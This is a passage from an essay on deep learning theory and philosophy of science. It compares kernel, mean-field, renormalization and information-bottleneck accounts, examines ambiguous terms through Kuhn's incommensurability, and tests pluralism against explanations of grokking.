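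Roberts and Yaida expect good quantitative agreement with most practical networks, because those networks have small ratios. They say they checked their formulas numerically, but the book omits the experiments. The ratio doesn't include the amount of training data, which also affects how well the kernel limit applies.

### Starting from a different limit

Mean-field theory has feature learning even at infinite width, without a correction. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* described the book as similar in spirit but expanding around a different limit. The commenter is a fan of the book but guessed that mean-field theory is the more relevant description.

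In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob supports this view by arguing that corrections to the kernel limit help only where the kernel already performs well. Kernel methods need exponentially many examples to learn some functions that SGD can learn, such as certain polynomials whose terms build on one another. According to Vaintrob, they still need exponentially many examples with the corrections.

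A simple equation shows how corrections can fail in this way. Mean-field theories use a condition called self-consistency: each particle responds to the average of all the particles, and their responses have to add up to that same average. For a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other, the average magnetization $m$ satisfies

$$m=\tanh(Km),$$

where $K$ is the strength of the interaction. If $K$ is below 1, the only solution is $m=0$. If $K=1.5$, there are also solutions at $m=\pm0.86$, and the magnet settles into one of them. But someone who starts from $m=0$ and substitutes it into the right-hand side gets zero every time, however often they repeat the step. Starting from $m=0.5$ leads to 0.86. Networks are more complicated, but Vaintrob's complaint about the kernel limit is similar, in that a small correction to the wrong solution doesn't lead to the right one.

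Vaintrob also tested self-consistency directly. He trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two inputs, and the neurons' incoming weights formed a cloverleaf pattern. He then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each combined with the trained network's fixed output. Together, the new neurons formed the same cloverleaf and had a similar loss. When the fixed output came from a more kernel-like network, the patterns didn't match. This is a good demonstration for one small network, though he notes that networks with one hidden layer are an especially easy case.

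Vaintrob thinks it makes no sense to ask whether real models are in the kernel regime or the mean-field regime, because the distinction applies only to infinite networks. He says some behavior of finite networks resembles the kernel limit, as in classifying MNIST digits, and some resembles the mean-field limit, as in modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock).

He is right that a whole network need not belong to either regime, but a corrected kernel calculation and a mean-field calculation can still give conflicting predictions for a single measurement, such as one network's test error. Neither theory is a coarser version of the other, so they are not stages of one description.

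### An exact mapping that explains little

Some researchers have suggested that deep networks themselves perform renormalization, with each layer giving a coarser summary of the data than the last. Mehta and Schwab made this precise for restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns a probability distribution. Such a machine has visible units $v$, which represent the data, and hidden units $h$. It assigns an energy $E(v,h)$ to each combination of their values, and lower energy means higher probability.

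They compared it with a renormalization method due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff. In that method, one couples the original spins $v$ to a smaller set of new spins $h$ through a function $T(v,h)$, then sums over the original spins. If $H(v)$ is the energy of the original spins, the energy of the new ones is given by

$$e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)}.$$

Mehta and Schwab set $T(v,h)=-E(v,h)+H(v)$. The right-hand side then becomes $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$, which also determines the probabilities of the machine's hidden units, so the two descriptions of $h$ are identical.

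The mapping is exact, but it follows almost immediately from the choice of $T$. As Mehta and Schwab note, it doesn't depend on the form of $E$, so it also covers machines whose hidden units don't summarize the data. Suppose the visible units are independent coin flips and the hidden units have no connection to them. The machine can reproduce the data perfectly, which is the condition for an exact renormalization step, although its hidden units contain no information about the data. We therefore can't tell from the mapping whether training finds useful large-scale features. When the step is only approximate, the two methods also minimize different quantities.

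Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick object to comparing renormalization with unsupervised learning, in which a system looks for patterns without being told what to predict. Physicists decide in advance that they care about large-scale properties. They can replace the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a liquid with a temperature to predict whether it will burn someone's finger, but the temperature might be useless for predicting something else. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick conclude that an effective theory makes sense only once someone has specified the features of interest. Mehta and Schwab had acknowledged that the task decides what is relevant in supervised learning, but their mapping concerns the unsupervised case, where the objection is strongest.

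### Removing what the data can't teach

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024) take a more concrete approach in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*. They start from a detailed theory, the Gaussian process description of infinitely wide networks, and use how easily the kernel learns a pattern as the scale. They also ask whether the calculation makes anything easier.

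Any function is a sum of patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. With $\eta$ training examples and a ridge parameter $\sigma^2$, which allows for noise in the labels, the learner recovers on average a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2/\eta}$$

of pattern $k$, when both $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$ are large. Patterns with eigenvalues far below $\sigma^2/\eta$ are practically unlearnable. Howard and colleagues average over these patterns and calculate how they affect the learnable ones. In the simplest case, the only effect is to change the ridge parameter. When the unlearnable patterns are correlated, the change can differ from one input to another.

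The benign overfitting example is a case of this, where the weak inputs are the unlearnable patterns. Bartlett's account of that example and the renormalization account are therefore the same result in different words. Ridge regression on the ten strong inputs is a coarser version of the full model, and its constant can be derived from the full model. The approximation works because there are a hundred times as many weak inputs as training examples.

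In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) add the rescaling step that physicists need to classify terms as relevant or irrelevant. They assume that the eigenvalues fall as a power law, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as they do for many real datasets. The number of learnable patterns then grows as $P^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $P$ is the number of examples. For $\alpha=0.2$, ten times as much data makes about 6.8 times as many patterns learnable. They also include a weak interaction of strength $U$ between patterns, which can represent either the effect of finite width or a change to the loss.

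One simulation compared a system with 1,000 examples to one with 500. With the same settings, the smaller system had larger errors. Changing its ridge parameter and $U$ as the renormalization equations prescribe made its errors match those of the larger system on the patterns they shared, after adjusting for the number of examples. The two systems are stages of one description in the strict sense, since the constants of one can be calculated from those of the other using the equations.

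The theory is seriously limited as an explanation of generalization. It assumes strong regularization and neglects differences between random draws of the dataset, and under these assumptions it predicts that training error and test error are equal. The scaling law that Peraza Coppola and colleagues calculate is for training loss.

### Scales, locality and universality

Effective theories work best in physics when the details are at a very different scale from the quantities of interest. The benign overfitting example has such a gap, because the strong inputs have a thousand times the variance of the weak ones, but a power-law spectrum doesn't. With $\alpha=0.2$, a learner that recovers half of pattern 1,000 recovers about 94% of pattern 100 and 6% of pattern 10,000, so no natural boundary separates the patterns worth keeping from the rest. This rules out simply dropping every pattern beyond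 some point. It doesn't rule out an effective theory, since physicists use renormalization for systems without a gap, removing details a little at a time.

The lack of locality is a bigger problem. In most physical systems, things interact mainly with their neighbors. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the interaction is proportional to the square of the total squared error, so every pattern affects every other. A term in a physical theory normally has one exponent that describes how fast it grows or shrinks with scale, but this interaction has a range of exponents, which they call a scaling interval. In the case they treat most fully, with $\alpha=0.2$, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. The interaction is still clearly relevant, but the equations depend explicitly on scale and don't have the usual kind of fixed point.

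The same lack of locality makes mean-field theory more accurate. Vaintrob explains that replacing a particle's surroundings with an average works well when each particle interacts with many others, as neurons in a fully connected layer do. Physicists need renormalization more when local effects make the average misleading. His team is still pursuing renormalization for real networks, which he expects to be much too complex for a single simple average to describe.

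There is some evidence of universality, but people use the word to mean different things. Simon and colleagues note that different models have similar inductive biases and internal representations, and they compare this to universality in physics. They also observe that these similarities have become more common as practitioners have converged on best practices. Similar training methods and data could produce similar models whether or not the mathematics of renormalization applies, so the similarities alone are weak evidence that it does.

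Peraza Coppola and colleagues derive a stronger kind of universality. In their theory, networks with different values of $U$ become more alike as the data grow, and all approach the Gaussian process. But the approach can be extremely slow. With the exponents from their simulations, the main part of the loss falls like $P^{-1/6}$ and the slowest-decaying correction falls like $P^{-1/3}$. Making that correction ten times smaller relative to the loss would take a million times as much data. They acknowledge that the corrections may matter at any realistic amount of data.

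This prediction seems to conflict with the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, where the networks' advantage over their kernels grew with more data. The experiments don't refute the theory, because they measured test error and the theory covers only weakly nonlinear networks. But anyone applying the theory to those image classifiers would have to explain why the gap widened.

Universality also makes it harder to test explanations against each other. Finite width and a change to the loss function can produce the same interaction, so a good fit to the measured loss curve supports the effective theory but does not show which one produced the interaction. An experimenter would have to vary the width and the loss function separately to find out.

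## Shared words with different meanings

Learning theorists use "universality" and other words in more than one sense. This could be a problem for the test of rivalry, which compares claims about the same question. If two theories use a word differently, their claims may seem to conflict or agree when they don't. Some philosophers have argued that the problem may be more serious, because two theories may have no common language for stating and comparing their claims. They call such theories incommensurable.

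### What incommensurability is

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both introduced the term "incommensurability" into the philosophy of science in 1962. They took it from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length. Kuhn used it broadly in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In his view, scientists on opposite sides of a revolution disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, use the same words with different meanings, and even see different things when they look at the same object.

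Feyerabend's version, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, was about concepts. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a thrown stone by its impetus, an inner force that keeps it moving. Newton's momentum can have the same numerical value, but in his theory a moving body needs no force to keep moving. Nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms, because the concept depends on a law that Newton rejected.

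Kuhn later narrowed his claim to small groups of related terms within a mostly shared vocabulary, in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983). In *The Road since Structure* (1991), he explained it as a mismatch between classifications. Two kinds of thing can't overlap unless one includes the other. For example, no dog is also a cat. Ptolemy's followers counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. Their two categories overlap but neither includes the other, so one vocabulary can't contain both as kinds.

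Incommensurability differs from inconsistency, because two statements can contradict each other only if they share enough meaning for one to deny what the other asserts. It also differs from a difference of topic, because incommensurable theories describe the same subject, as Ptolemy and Copernicus both described the motions of the planets. A theory of tides and a theory of birdsong also use different concepts, but nobody expects either to replace the other, because their subjects are different.

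### Four ambiguous words

**Feature.** In kernel theory, the features of an input are the components of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which stay fixed during training. Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated" but say everyone requires at least a change in the hidden activations (the outputs of a network's inner neurons) for a given input. Interpretability researchers usually use the word for a meaningful direction in activation space. Others look for a kernel that has adapted to the data.

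A network can meet one of these criteria but not another. In the linear network where only the first layer is trained, the activations change but the neural tangent kernel doesn't. An untrained network can also have a direction that tracks a meaningful property. For example, if its first layer is linear and invertible, some direction in that layer gives the average brightness of an image. Researchers can check all these criteria on the same network, so "does it learn features?" combines several questions, each of which they can answer.

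In SLT, **generalization error** usually means the error of the prediction made by averaging predictions over the posterior. Murfet told Filan that probably no single setting of the weights can make this averaged prediction. The Gibbs error is the average error of individual draws from the posterior, while practitioners measure the test error of one trained network.

Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two networks, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label of an image. Their individual log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and the Gibbs error is the average of these, 1.20. Averaging the two predictions first gives a probability of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. It is easy to convert between these quantities once the posterior is known. How closely SGD follows the posterior is a separate question that has to be tested empirically.

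In SLT, a **phase transition** is a shift of the posterior as the number of examples $n$ grows. Others use the term for an abrupt change during training. If training makes one pass through a stream of new text, each step adds examples, so a step corresponds roughly to a value of $n$. If training reuses a fixed dataset, $n$ is constant, so the posterior stays the same even when the network changes abruptly.

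Murfet was careful about this difference. He also suggested that large models might have transitions that their loss curves don't show, because while one part of the model reaches a plateau, another may be steadily memorizing the names of US presidents, which keeps the total loss falling. His group therefore freezes all the weights outside one component and estimates the learning coefficient for that component alone. A jump in this estimate is evidence that the component has changed, but the estimate depends on the current weights, so it can jump even when the posterior for the full dataset hasn't changed.

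**Compression** can mean compressing the training data into the weights, as in a short code for the labels, or compressing inputs into hidden representations that keep less information about them. A network that has memorized random labels has hardly compressed them, but its last layer may reduce every image to one of ten classes, which keeps at most 3.3 bits about the image. Conversely, a network whose layers copy their input has a very short description but loses no information about the input.

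*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* (2017) measured a network's complexity by the information in its weights and found a sharp transition between overfitting and underfitting on random labels, as its theory predicted. Evidence of this kind doesn't show that the hidden layers discard information about their inputs, which was long disputed.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

The mutual information $I(X;T)$ is the number of bits that a layer's activations $T$ provide about the input $X$. Naftali Tishby and others had proposed that a good summary of $X$ for predicting a label $Y$ minimizes

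$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much information about the label is worth. They called this the information bottleneck.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied the idea to training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their network had seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, with tanh activations. It learned to sort the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings into two classes. They estimated the information in each layer by dividing each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins. In an initial "fitting" phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a longer "compression" phase, their information about the input fell.

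Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought compression explained why deep networks generalize. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) summarizes the reasoning that a network is less likely to overfit if it discards information irrelevant to the label. They attributed the compression to the noise in SGD. Late in training, the gradient's variation between batches exceeds its average size. The weights then move randomly among settings with low training error, and they thought this erased irrelevant details of the input.

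Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). But when they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins, the information about the input only rose. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimator.

They explained the contrast with a single neuron whose activation is $\tanh(wX)$, where $X$ is Gaussian. When the activation is sorted into 30 bins, the binned value has 2.6 bits of information about $X$ at $w=0.1$, 4.9 bits at $w=1$ and 2.0 bits at $w=10$. For very large $w$ it has about 1 bit, because nearly every activation falls into one of the two end bins. So as the weights grow during training, the measured information rises and then falls. But the neuron never loses information about $X$, because the exact activation determines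 $X$ at every $w$. ReLU has no upper limit, so large activations don't pile up in a top bin.

The exact mutual information is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs and standard activations. To get a finite number, an analyst has to add bins or noise that the network doesn't have, and the result can then differ between networks that compute the same function. In the toy network $abx$, suppose $x$ has variance 1 and the analyst adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden value $ax$. The information is then $\frac12\log_2(1+a^2)$ bits, which is 1.16 for the weights $(a,b)=(2,3)$ and 0.5 for $(1,6)$. Both settings compute $6x$, so they have the same test error.

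Saxe and colleagues also tested the claims about noise and generalization:

- Full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, produced about as much compression in tanh networks as SGD did.
- Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted modestly. Deep linear networks didn't compress, whether they generalized well or badly.
- In a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, information about the irrelevant inputs did fall. But it fell while the network was fitting the relevant ones, and the total information rose.

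Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while Saxe and colleagues' paper was still under review. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), they wrote on the public review site that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. They also argued that better estimators couldn't settle the matter, because they had calculated the information exactly in their linear networks and the result still depended on the noise they had assumed.

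Later experiments supported each side in part. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted the bins to the activations and found compression without saturation. The amount varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, mentions a study in which ReLU networks compressed only when training included weight decay.

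Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem of infinite information by rounding every activation in their networks to a small number of values during training. The networks therefore lost the information that rounding removed, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much remained. In all their experiments the output layer compressed. With tanh, the last hidden layer compressed too, but with ReLU no hidden layer did. They concluded that the original result was not an artifact of binning, and that the critics were right that some networks don't compress. Their results don't show which bins suit an ordinary network, whose activations are much more precise.

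A general compression phase now looks unlikely. Lorenzen and colleagues list studies from a review by Bernhard Geiger, including six that observed compression, six that didn't and nine with mixed results. One of the six that didn't, by Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi, examined infinitely wide networks. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Geiger considers the absence of compression more likely.

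Simon and colleagues still expect some account of learning as compression to hold for both the weights and the hidden representations. The successful bounds from Finzi and colleagues support this only for the weights.

### Fact or measurement?

Both sides of the information bottleneck dispute agreed that the binned information falls in the original tanh network. They disagreed about whether this number measures something the network does, and more data from the same network couldn't have resolved that. Calling an estimate incorrect assumes there is a correct finite value to estimate, and Saxe and colleagues denied that there was one for these networks.

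The dispute over what causes compression was factual. Full-batch training produced compression by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own measure, so the claim that compression requires batch noise fails even under their meaning of "information". The evidence about generalization is less decisive. A network can compress and still overfit, so compression isn't sufficient for good generalization, but it might still help on average.

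### Is translation always possible?

"Phase transition" is the best candidate for partial incommensurability in Kuhn's later sense. The term can mean an abrupt change in a network during training or a shift in the posterior. These may be the same events in deep linear networks, as Murfet thinks. But a network can change abruptly while its posterior stays fixed, and a posterior can shift without any training run making the same jump. The two categories therefore overlap without either including the other, like the Ptolemaic and Copernican lists of planets. Someone who treats them as one category may wrongly infer from a jump in training that the posterior has shifted.

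However, all these theories share one mathematics and describe a system whose every weight and activation an experimenter can record. A theorist can define both kinds of transition in the same notation and give them different names. Donald Davidson objected more generally in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that Kuhn's skill at explaining old theories in modern language counts against their being untranslatable. Kuhn answered that a historian can learn an old vocabulary without finding modern equivalents for it. His answer has little force for the four words discussed here because, unlike with "impetus", a theorist can add their definitions to a mathematical theory without giving up its other laws.

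The reply therefore rebuts the claim of incommensurability, but translating between theories takes more than a complete record of the network. In the bottleneck dispute, both sides could record every activation exactly, but the record didn't determine a finite value for the information. Similarly, a posterior depends on a prior, and an infinite-width limit depends on a rule for widening the network. A translation has to include these choices, or people may mistake a difference in assumptions for a disagreement about the network.

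Translation can also lose information. For example, if a hidden layer is described only by the similarities between its activations, $h(x)\cdot h(x')$, the description determines whether some direction separates dogs from cats in a set of images, but not whether a single neuron does. This is because rotating all the activations together can change each neuron's values while leaving every similarity unchanged. Interpretability researchers often care about that difference, because many of their methods assume they can locate a feature in particular parts of a network.

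## Pluralism and perspectivism, tested on delayed generalization

Theorists who can state all their claims in the same language may still disagree about how many theories they should end up with. Philosophers of science have defended at least three answers: combine several theories case by case, accept each theory as knowledge from its own standpoint, or look for one theory that underlies the rest.

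### Three positions and their critics

Sandra Mitchell defends the first answer in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003). One of her examples is the division of labor among ants and bees, where some workers tend the young while others forage. Biologists have separate models of this, based on genetic differences between workers, on learning, and on workers doing whatever job they come across. Each model describes what a colony would be like if only one cause were at work, so the models don't conflict in the abstract. But an actual colony has a single causal history, so a biologist explaining its division of labor has to find out which causes operated and how they combined.

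The second answer is perspectivism. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere compares theories to color vision. People with two types of color receptor and people with three see the same fruit differently, and neither sees the fruit's one true color. In Giere's view, scientists can likewise say only how the world is according to some theory or instrument. Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) ties perspectives to scientific communities at particular times and treats many models as ways of exploring what is possible.

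Unifiers think having several theories is temporary. They expect one theory to underlie the rest, as Newton's theory of gravity underlies Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

Margaret Morrison objected in 2011 that perspectivism doesn't help when models of the same system are inconsistent. Nuclear physicists use one model in which the nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and another in which protons and neutrons move almost independently in shells. Each predicts things that the other doesn't. Morrison thought that calling them two perspectives only hides the fact that physicists don't know what the nucleus is like. Massimi can reply that the models conflict only if both are meant to describe the actual nucleus, and that models can be used to explore possibilities instead. That reply works for models at an early stage, but it leaves unanswered Morrison's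 question of what the nucleus is like.

Anjan Chakravartty argued in 2010 that perspectivism may collapse into ordinary realism. Water flows through a pipe like a continuous fluid and jostles pollen grains like a collection of molecules. These are facts about how water behaves under different conditions, and they are true from every standpoint. Giere could correctly answer that even these facts have to be stated in some theory's concepts, but such statements can still be true for everyone.

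Mitchell's approach is hard to apply when causes interact so strongly that models of each one alone are little help in understanding their combined effect, and she offers no general method for integrating models. Morrison challenged unifiers in *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000), arguing that mathematics can unify phenomena without identifying what produces them.

### Why generalization comes late

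Grokking is a good test case because researchers have proposed many explanations for it and experiments on it take little compute. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022. In a typical experiment, a small network learns addition modulo 113 from some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the others. Much later, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

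Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a shift between two training regimes. The network starts in the lazy regime, where it behaves like a kernel method and fits the training data with its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, it generalizes only after learning better ones in the rich regime. Learning a quadratic function of $D$ inputs takes a number of examples proportional to $D^2$ with the kernel, but a number proportional to $D$ can be enough for a network that learns features. Grokking should occur when the number of examples is between these two amounts.

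They tested this by multiplying a network's output by a factor $\alpha$, with larger values making training lazier. In a network with one hidden layer, a large $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and a small one eliminated it. Reducing $\alpha$ also nearly eliminated the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, although that network used a different loss and optimizer. In another experiment, they ranked patterns from easiest to hardest for the initial kernel to learn, then took the labels from one pattern at a time. The network generalized immediately on pattern 1, after a delay on pattern 70, and never on pattern 100.

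Lazy training can also come from large starting weights or small targets. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) therefore treats grokking as a result of poor initialization.

Many explanations give weight decay a central role. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the solution of the rich regime. The four-weight model, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, shows how the starting scale and weight decay can combine to produce this. With a penalty $\frac\beta2\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$ and all the weights starting at $\alpha$, gradient flow gives

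$$w_i=2\bigl(\alpha e^{-\beta t}\bigr)^2\sinh(2sx_i),$$

where $s$ adjusts to keep the training example fitted. This is the earlier solution with $\alpha$ replaced by $\alpha e^{-\beta t}$. Weight decay therefore moves the network slowly through the solutions that smaller starting weights would have given.

Suppose $\alpha=10$, $\beta=0.01$, and the true function is $x_2$. The network fits its one training example, $x=(1,2)$ with label 2, by about time 0.002. At that point, its squared error on new inputs (uncorrelated, with unit variance) is 0.20. The error is still 0.19 at time 230 but falls to 0.012 by time 460. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, and removing it leaves the error at 0.20 permanently. Starting from $\alpha=0.01$ removes the delay. In this model, the delay depends on both initialization and weight decay, so it is a mistake to ask which one explains grokking.

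### Why the network leaves the memorizing solution

The lazy-to-rich account explains more about timing than about which solution the network ends up with. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) address the second question in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that a network contains two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism, one that memorizes the training examples and one that computes the general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay favors efficient circuits, so the general one eventually takes over if it is more efficient, even if it develops more slowly.

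Each new training example makes memorizing more expensive, but the general circuit handles new examples at no extra cost. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on one-layer transformers:

- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, needed larger weights for equally confident answers as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general rule did not.
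- **Ungrokking.** A network that had grokked went back to low test accuracy after further training on a small enough subset of the data. The transition was sharp, and it occurred at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks should improve late but only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that reached 83% test accuracy.

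Ungrokking is impressive evidence because nobody had reported it before, and the lazy-to-rich account gave no reason to expect it. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because Varma and colleagues' theory allowed it but did not require it. They concede that their explanation is incomplete, since grokking can happen without weight decay, and suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent might play a similar role in those cases.

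Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, also predict a threshold, but for a Bayesian posterior. Their networks train with added noise until the distribution of weights stops changing. One task is to learn a function with a linear part and a cubic part. Before the transition, no neuron is tuned to the cubic part. After it, some neurons align with the function's direction while others don't, much as droplets form in water vapor while the rest stays gas. In their theory the transition occurs when

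$$\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dN}\approx30.2,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of inputs, $N$ the number of neurons and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The prior variance of the output weights is proportional to $\sigma_a^2$. With their starting values of 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, this gives $\sigma^2=0.18$. Ensembles of 200 networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled the networks up.

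This is a successful quantitative prediction about feature learning, but it doesn't directly explain why generalization is delayed. The transition comes from changing the data, noise or width, whereas a network that groks usually trains on a fixed dataset. Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error from the main calculation. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) give a different phase-transition account and derive the distribution of grokking times for two simple, exactly solvable models.

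The two thresholds would conflict if both were applied to the same network. In Rubin and colleagues' Bayesian formula, quadrupling the weight decay on the output layer divides $\sigma_a^2$ by four, so the critical number of examples doubles. Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical number would not depend on the strength of weight decay, and their experiments on transformers supported this. The two results are compatible because the networks, losses and training noise were different. But the Bayesian formula can't explain ungrokking in those transformers without modification.

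In another group of explanations, grokking happens when a network becomes simpler. Branton DeMoss and colleagues, in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), estimated a network's complexity by how far they could compress it. In regularized networks, complexity rose during memorization and fell as the networks began to generalize, but it stayed high in unregularized ones. This fits the idea of efficient circuits well, but the measurement alone doesn't identify what causes complexity to fall.

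### When arithmetic gets in the way

Some of grokking's apparent dependence on weight decay comes from rounding errors. Classifiers usually use the softmax function to convert their output scores, called logits, into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. In the common 32-bit number format, adding a number smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, the computer rounds the loss to zero, and the part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit vanishes.

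Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that generalization stopped when these errors began. Generalization stopped earlier with 16-bit numbers and later with 64-bit ones. They replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. Networks that had stayed at chance on test data now grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially.

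Prieto and colleagues also trace the delay to the weight growth that the margin theorems describe. Once a network gets every training example right, much of each gradient step goes to scaling up the logits, which changes none of the predictions. When they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. They argue that weight decay works because it counteracts the same growth.

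*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrected the rounding error without changing the loss function. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks with the corrected version grokked faster and averaged 100% test accuracy, against 94% for the standard version. On another task without weight decay, a network with standard softmax reached 61% and then fell to 23%, while the corrected one continued to 85%.

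The correction also eliminated spikes in the loss that some researchers had proposed as a cause of grokking. When the rounding error switches off part of the gradient, the optimizer's running estimate of gradient size shrinks. If the gradient then returns, the optimizer divides it by this small estimate and takes a very large step, which makes the loss spike. Since networks grokked faster without the spikes, they can't be a general cause of grokking. They might still have helped in particular setups, for example by reducing the effective learning rate.

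### What the interventions separate

| Intervention | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the output scale | The delay shrank or vanished in Kumar and colleagues' networks | A lazy start can cause the delay |
| Remove weight decay | Some networks still grokked while their weights grew | Grokking needs neither weight decay nor shrinking weights |
| Change the strength of weight decay | The critical dataset size stayed the same for Varma and colleagues | Supports relative efficiency as the cause of the threshold |
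| Increase precision or correct softmax | Generalization continued for longer | Rounding errors can stop generalization, but don't explain every delay |
| Block growth along the weights | The delay vanished for Prieto and colleagues | Growing logits can cause the delay |

The results rule out some general explanations of grokking. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and growing weights, so an explanation that requires weights to shrink can't be general. Their network also used a squared loss, which has no softmax, so rounding errors in softmax can't be a general explanation either. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal role of weight size unclear. That seems fair because weight size affects laziness, efficiency and logit size at once.

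The experiments don't settle whether laziness and growing logits are separate causes of the delay. Reducing the output scale makes training less lazy, but it also shrinks the logits. Blocking growth along the weights might also make a network change its features sooner. Prieto and colleagues accept that laziness explains part of the delay, and add that rounding errors explain why networks often need regularization to leave the lazy regime. An experimenter could test whether the causes are separate by blocking growth along the weights and measuring how quickly the neural tangent kernel changes. If it changes much earlier than usual, the two explanations probably describe one process.

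Mitchell's pluralism fits most of this evidence. Starting scale, dataset size, weight decay and numerical precision are different causes, and a single training run can involve all of them. But researchers had to reject some claims before they could integrate the accounts. Kumar and colleagues' account is compatible with weight decay having an effect, but not with the claim that weight decay is necessary for delayed generalization.

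Perspectivism adds less. A network stops learning in 32-bit arithmetic and continues in 64-bit arithmetic, and both facts hold from every standpoint, as Chakravartty would expect. How sudden grokking looks does depend on the measurement, since accuracy can jump while the loss changes more gradually, but specifying the measurement removes the disagreement.

Attempts to unify the explanations have partly succeeded. Kumar and colleagues say their account subsumes earlier ones based on the size of the starting weights, and they support this by showing that output scale has the same effect. They haven't derived the critical dataset size or ungrokking, both of which a unified theory would have to predict from the equations of training.

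### Is learning mechanics pluralism or unification?

Simon and colleagues call the current perspectives on deep learning complementary because each one either aims at a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one. They agree with the statistical perspective that networks prefer simple functions, but think only a study of training can show how that preference arises. The information-theoretic perspective describes learning as compression, and they think a theory of training would also have to explain how networks compress.

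This is closer to unification than to Mitchell's pluralism. In her example, the models of genetic differences and learning contribute on equal terms to explaining a colony. Simon and colleagues give learning mechanics a special position, and the other perspectives mostly provide questions for it or rest on assumptions it has yet to explain. They want it to start from first principles and to cover training, hidden representations and final weights "in a single picture". They are more pluralist about what lies outside it, since they don't expect it to describe everything and they leave room for interpretability research.

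Simon and colleagues' argument for complementarity is also weaker than it looks. They describe how each perspective relates to learning mechanics, but two theories can both benefit from a third and still contradict each other. For example, a better theory of training would benefit both an account of grokking that relies on loss spikes and one that relies on efficient circuits, but the two accounts conflict on whether the spikes are needed. To show that the perspectives are compatible, Simon and colleagues would have to compare the perspectives' claims directly.

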